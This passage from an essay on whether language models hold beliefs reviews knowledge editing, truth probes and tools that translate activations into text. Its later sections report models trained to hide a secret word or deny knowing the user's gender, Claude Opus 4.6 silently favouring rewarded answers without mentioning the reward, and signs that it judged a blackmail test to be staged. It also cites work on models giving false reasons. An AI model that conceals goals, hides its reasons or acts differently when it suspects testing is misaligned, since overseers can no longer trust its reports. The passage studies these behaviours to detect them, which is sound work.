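Edits like this changed the model's answers to rephrased questions as well as to the original prompt. But Meng and colleagues note that the associations run in one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle need not change its answer to a question about Seattle's landmarks. A person who believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle can usually use that belief to answer both kinds of question.

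In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the effect that causal tracing had found at that layer. Tracing was almost no help in choosing where to edit. Some layers worked better than others, whatever tracing showed for the particular fact, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that tracing found where the model keeps that fact.

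Each layer adds its output to the same running total, so editing a layer can override a fact even if that layer contributed little to recalling it. A successful edit therefore shows that researchers can change the answer from that layer, but doesn't show that they have found the belief there.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about single units. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for the units in BERT that contribute most to filling in a fact, such as the capital of a country. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) replied in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that the same methods also pick out units for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun. They argue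 that the units store patterns in how words go together, and that such patterns don't amount to knowledge. An intervention that changes one word in one kind of sentence can't show whether a unit stores knowledge or only a pattern of this kind.

Side effects are a better test, if we know which ones to expect. Egan points out that even on a common-sense view, beliefs don't change strictly one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by phone. Likewise, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, and should still place the Louvre in Paris. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found that editing methods often failed to make the related changes.

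*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods more strictly and found a success rate of 38.5%, where earlier evaluations had reported 96.8%. A major cause of the gap was that the earlier tests gave the model the correct words of the answer up to each point, so it only had to predict the next one. When the researchers made edits one after another in the same model, the methods failed badly by the thousandth edit.

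Language models thus offer only partial support for a hidden code. A fact can be separate enough for researchers to change one answer and some of its paraphrases. But it is not as separate as the word processor's sentence, because edits also change other facts, fail to update the fact's consequences and damage the model as they accumulate. Better methods might reduce these problems, so the failures don't rule out such a code.

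### What a truth probe measures

Finding a fact in the weights still wouldn't show that the model believes it. A model can represent that the Earth is flat because a character in a story says so, or because a user asked it to suppose it. Researchers looking for something closer to belief train probes to tell true statements from false ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements (described in Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). An ordinary failure to generalize would leave a probe at about 50% accuracy, so scoring well below that means the probe had found something reliable other than truth.

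A simple case shows how this happens. Imagine that a model encodes two properties, each as 1 for yes and −1 for no:

| Statement | Is it true? | Does it pair Paris with France? | First plus twice the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 1 |

When the training statements contain no negations, the two properties are always the same, so training can't separate them. A probe that adds the first to twice the second gets both positive statements right and both negative ones wrong. A probe that uses only the first property gets all four right, but training on the positive statements gives no reason to prefer it.

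*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that one direction in several language models separated true from false statements in general. A second direction also separated them, but it pointed the opposite way for negated statements. The general direction was found by training probes on both positive and negated statements. This suggests that some earlier probes failed because of their training examples, rather than because the models lacked a general distinction between truth and falsehood.

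Even a probe that handles negation well may not measure belief. Suppose a model always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model believes this, a probe for its beliefs should classify the statement as true, but researchers who train and score the probe against the facts will count that as an error. A probe with perfect accuracy on such cases would be detecting whether statements are true, not whether the model believes them, perhaps from information that the model holds but doesn't use.

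Statements that the model gets wrong are therefore especially useful. Millière and Buckner describe a test for grammar. When a model wrongly produces a plural verb, researchers can check whether the probe also classifies the subject as plural, then shift the activations towards singular and see whether the verb changes. The same method could be used in the Sydney example. If the probe classifies the false statement as true, and shifting the activations towards false makes the model answer "Canberra", this would be good evidence that the activations held the mistaken belief.

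### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four conditions for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief, as Millière and Buckner report:

- *Accuracy*: it should track the truth.
- *Coherence*: it should be logically consistent. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95, it should give the negation 0.05.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it should work across subjects, from geography to medicine.
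- *Use*: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

Current methods don't meet these standards. A system whose states had no tendency to be true would hardly have beliefs, but a standard of accuracy can't require every state to be true, because beliefs can be false.

None of these conditions requires a separate part for each belief. If one direction marks any statement the model takes to be true, that direction isn't specific to any one belief. The statement's content would be elsewhere in the activations, just as an "approved" stamp doesn't contain the text of the document it marks. This arrangement differs from the one Ramsey and colleagues looked for in Network A, but it could still let a researcher read what a model believes at a given moment.

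Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world, including carrying information, affecting behaviour and sharing the structure of what they represent. But they also require beliefs to combine with desires to produce action, and it is unclear whether a model has stable dispositions to act. Its behaviour in games suggests that it might, though they don't consider the evidence decisive. A model that gives different answers when the wording of a question changes may not have a settled view.

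Cappelen and Dever take the opposite approach, according to Millière and Buckner, and give a reason to ascribe beliefs without examining the model's internals. They argue that we readily say a chatbot answered a question, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer. But this argument relies heavily on a chatbot's "answering" being the same act as a person's, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute.

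People also believe things to different degrees, and measuring a model's confidence is difficult. One could ask a model the same question many times and count its answers, but the counts depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If the model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. It would be odd to say that changing this setting makes the model more or less convinced. Keeling and Street, whom Millière and Buckner cite, also doubt that one can infer a model's confidence in a proposition from the probability of certain words, or trust its reports about its own confidence.

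Gradual learning raises a related problem. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, asks when a network in training begins to represent a pattern, and whether it represents the pattern better as its accuracy improves. A symbolic system either stores a sentence or doesn't. Ramsey and colleagues stopped training Network A once every true sentence scored above 0.9, but nothing special happens at that value, and there is no sharp point in the weights' gradual change at which the network came to believe that dogs have fur.

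### When more than one interpretation fits

All these standards depend on there being a definite answer to what a system believes. In a 1974 passage that Chalmers quotes, the philosopher David Lewis described the general task as working out a man's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean from every physical fact about him. Donald Davidson had posed a harder version, in which the interpreter knows only how the person behaves.

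Behaviour alone can leave beliefs and desires open even when a system is perfectly rational. Take an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella by multiplying how likely it thinks each outcome is by how much it values that outcome:

| | If it thinks rain is 50% likely | If it thinks rain is 25% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Value of having an umbrella in rain | 6 | 12 |
| Value of having an umbrella when it's dry | 3 | 2 |
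| Value of having no umbrella in rain | 0 | 0 |
| Value of having no umbrella when it's dry | 6 | 4 |
| Expected value of taking the umbrella | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected value of leaving it | 3 | 3 |

Both interpretations predict that the agent takes the umbrella, and they agree about every other choice that depends on rain, as long as the second always doubles the values for rain and reduces those for dry weather by a third. An observer who can look inside the agent may be able to choose between them. The first interpretation is more natural if one internal number is 0.5 in conditions where it rains half the time, and changes with the forecast while the values stay fixed.

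*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that the problem may remain even then. It draws on Quine and Davidson, who held that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. If so, a complete log of an AI system's beliefs and goals, which Chalmers sets as a long-term aim, would depend partly on the choices of whoever produced it. The abstract concludes that researchers must either abandon this approach to interpretation or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

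Internal evidence rules out many interpretations, but it can leave more than one possible, as with the two readings of the E6 direction in Othello-GPT. It is reasonable to prefer the reading on which the direction represents a disc, because that reading is simpler or matches how people think about the game. But that preference comes from the interpreter, not from the network's activations or weights.

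## Can a network's state be translated into sentences?

Chalmers gives researchers who want to read propositions from an AI system a concrete target, which he calls thought logging. A second system would take in the facts about a network's computation, and perhaps about its environment, and keep a running list of the network's propositional attitudes. For a program playing chess, a very simple log might look like this (a credence is a degree of belief):

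| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgment, credence 0.8 | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

Sentences like these express roles, negation and attitudes, which a list of active concepts such as *queen*, *f8* and *win* would leave open.

Chalmers thinks a system probably has infinitely many beliefs, in which case no log could list them all. Anyone who believes that the queen is on f8 arguably also believes that the queen is on f8 or it is raining in Paris, and infinitely many other sentences could follow the "or". Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments, logging only the most significant attitudes, or letting readers search for what they want to know. Some contents may also have no equivalent in any human language.

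Many language models write out their reasoning in sentences, but this reasoning can leave out important attitudes, and Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. Propositional probes read the activations instead, but only for a fixed list of names and relations. Other methods translate a language model's activations using its own vocabulary or its ability to write.

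### Reading a state through the output vocabulary

A language model chooses its next token by multiplying its final activation vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the vector is that token's score. The logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the activation vector $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer $\ell$:

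$$\text{scores}=W_U h_\ell$$

The method turns one activation vector into a ranked list of tokens, with no extra training. Barez and colleagues describe how a researcher might use it on a 12-layer model that reads "A B C A B". The token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rise to first place by the last layer.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers store information in the same format as the last one. Suppose that the row for *London* is (1, 0), the row for *Paris* is (0, 1), and an early layer holds (0.9, 0.2). If the remaining layers swap the two numbers, the final vector is (0.2, 0.9) and the model outputs "Paris", but the logit lens would decode the early state as "London".

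The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate conversion for each layer. But each conversion is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to leave out the intermediate steps that a researcher may want to see.

Models with planted secrets are a hard test for these methods. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each of which had learned to help users guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The best earlier technique for finding the word from the model's internals, which used the logit lens, was right only 4% of the time.

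### Letting the model describe a state

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) inserts an activation vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue. In the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", for example, the researchers replace the model's activation vector at the question mark with the one they want to read. If the model continues the pattern, it names whatever the inserted vector represents.

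Researchers can use other prompts to get other information. For example, they could insert the vector for "United Kingdom" into a prompt about largest cities and check whether the model outputs "London". The output can be a word or a whole passage, and this again requires no extra training. But as Barez and colleagues point out, the model has never had to continue from a transplanted vector, so it may lose or distort some of the information.

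Karvonen and colleagues tested this approach on biographical facts. They invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, drink, sport and so on, and trained language models on 500 texts about each person. They took activations from a short prompt that gave only a person's name, then asked about the other facts. The untrained method answered about 5% of the questions correctly on open models.

### Training a translator

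LatentQA trains a model to translate activations into sentences. Pan and colleagues built a dataset in which each example contains activations, a question about them and the right answer. They collected the activations by running a model on an instruction, such as one to show a brief sense of "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. For that instruction, the question might be how the assistant responds to the user, and the answer would mention self-assured victory. They then trained a second copy of the model to answer such questions from the activations.

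Karvonen and colleagues trained one of their translators on this dataset alone and tested it on models that had learned to assume the user's gender but deny knowing it. The best version was right 91% of the time. With the next-best learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, accuracy was 65%.

They call their more general translators activation oracles. To the LatentQA questions they added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations it receives. The full set had about a million examples. The oracle's prompt has one placeholder for each activation vector, followed by a question in ordinary language. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation vector $v$ to the placeholder's own activation vector $h$, rescaled to the same length:

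$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

An oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the logit-lens technique. In another test, models followed an instruction hidden in their prompts in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. The oracle scored 59% on this test, and the best earlier technique scored 52%. On the biographical facts, oracles for open models reached about 14%, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

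These oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, not the copies with secrets, so they had learned something general about reading activations. The biographical scores are low, but the highest achievable score is unclear. The models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the information in their activations may be unreliable.

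### Is it reading the state or the text?

Suppose a model has read an angry letter from a customer, and an oracle reports that the model thinks the customer is angry. The oracle may have reconstructed the letter from the model's activations and inferred the anger itself. Its report would then describe the letter correctly but would not be evidence that the model had judged the customer's mood. Researchers call this text inversion, and Barez and colleagues report that it is severe and common in existing translators.

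Powerful probes raise the same worry, because they can learn to do a task themselves instead of reading the answer from the network's state. The problem is worse here because the translator is a language model, which can already predict what people usually conclude from a letter. Activation oracles' training even includes recovering nearby text.

Planted secrets are the best answer to this objection so far. The secret word isn't in the prompt, so reconstructing the prompt doesn't reveal it. The base64 test is less clear, because an oracle could in principle recover the encoded instruction and decode it. Even the secret-word test uses models that researchers altered for one narrow purpose, and such a secret may be easier to find than something a model learned in ordinary training.

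Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage text inversion during training. They had another language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. It had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

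Another test compared an oracle with a model that reads the text. Each had to explain why Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Given the activations at the last 50 tokens, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 and beat Qwen3-8B, which had the full text. Given only the last token's activations, the oracle scored 1.26. The 50-token result is some evidence that the oracle used more than the text, although a stronger reader might have beaten it. On another set of tasks, oracles with special training never did better than simple linear probes.

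Oracles also tend to guess when they should decline to answer. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% on the answers kept, but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer. (The set-up differed from the one that gave 21%.) The method filters out random guesses but not a plausible inference from context, which the oracle might repeat all ten times.

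### Rebuilding the state from its description

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that requires no questions or answers for training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbalizer turns an activation vector $h$ into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation vector $\hat h$. An explanation counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate. Their measure is the fraction of variance explained:

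$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation vector, so a reconstructor that always output the average would score 0. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could have developed a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

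However, accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out text inversion. The reconstructor consists of the same early layers that produced the activation vector, so it might rebuild much of the vector from an explanation that simply repeated what the model had read. The reader would then learn nothing about how the model had interpreted the text. Before the main training, the researchers trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, and this alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4.

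The explanations also contain many false statements, and training didn't make these rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several tokens. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify a single claim. All these checks cover claims about the text, which are easier to check than claims about what the model is thinking because anyone can compare them with the text.

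In one intervention, researchers edited an explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activations as it wrote the second line of a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and reconstructed activation vectors from both versions. They then added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme, most often ending with "mouse" or "house". But the edited explanation contained both words, so the edit may only have made them more likely.

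Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed the explanation to say that even numbers carried a penalty, and added the resulting difference to the activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit.

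This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used, because going from a penalty on even numbers to an odd answer requires an inference. It still doesn't show that the sentence's structure mattered. A stricter test would change "even is rewarded and odd is penalized" to "odd is rewarded and even is penalized". The words are the same, so only their roles could account for a change in the model's answer.

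Attitudes are even harder to confirm. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but the explanations described the scenario as constructed. Nobody can check directly whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions became more common when the belief was more likely. They appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic.

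The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and in both the user and the model were discussing how to design evaluations. The explanations were right in the sense that the model represented the topic of evaluations, but it could do so without representing that an evaluation was taking place.

### The part of a state that a model can put into words

A translation can be accurate and still leave out most of what a network is doing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of its activations a model could put into words. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

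Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation vector $h_\ell$ would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. For one prompt, these effects form a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer, then read the activations with

$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

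where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. In the example with London and Paris, $J_\ell$ would swap the two numbers and so give the right reading. Averaging matters because one prompt can give a state an unusual effect on the output. The average instead shows which words the state tends to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not it says them now.

The lens gives each token its own direction at each layer. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. The J-space is the set of activation vectors that such small combinations can produce. When the researchers extracted vectors representing many concepts, typically only 6% to 7% of each vector's variance lay in the J-space.

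That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. When they swapped only the parts in the J-space, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance.

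The J-space also affects reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8. *Spider* appears in the readout of its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping *spider* for *ant* changes the answer to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

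Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. It is also evidence against the possibility that the *ant* direction already contains some of the answer "6".

Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the direction for the language's name with that of another language. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

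| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still notices an inserted French sentence |

*Spanish* appeared in the readout during all four tasks, but the swap made a difference only in the first two. A log that recorded "the passage is in Spanish" would be correct each time but wouldn't show when the model was using that representation. The lens also produces single tokens instead of sentences, so someone would still have to work out how the tokens combine.

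In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. It broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing the directions for those numbers changed the answer. Changing the same directions while the model was continuing the text did not affect where it broke the lines. Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

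Chalmers counts even a thermostat's representation of the temperature as an attitude in his generalized sense. By that standard, the line's length belongs in the log, even if counting characters seems too automatic to be a thought. A translator that reads only what the model is ready to say would miss it.
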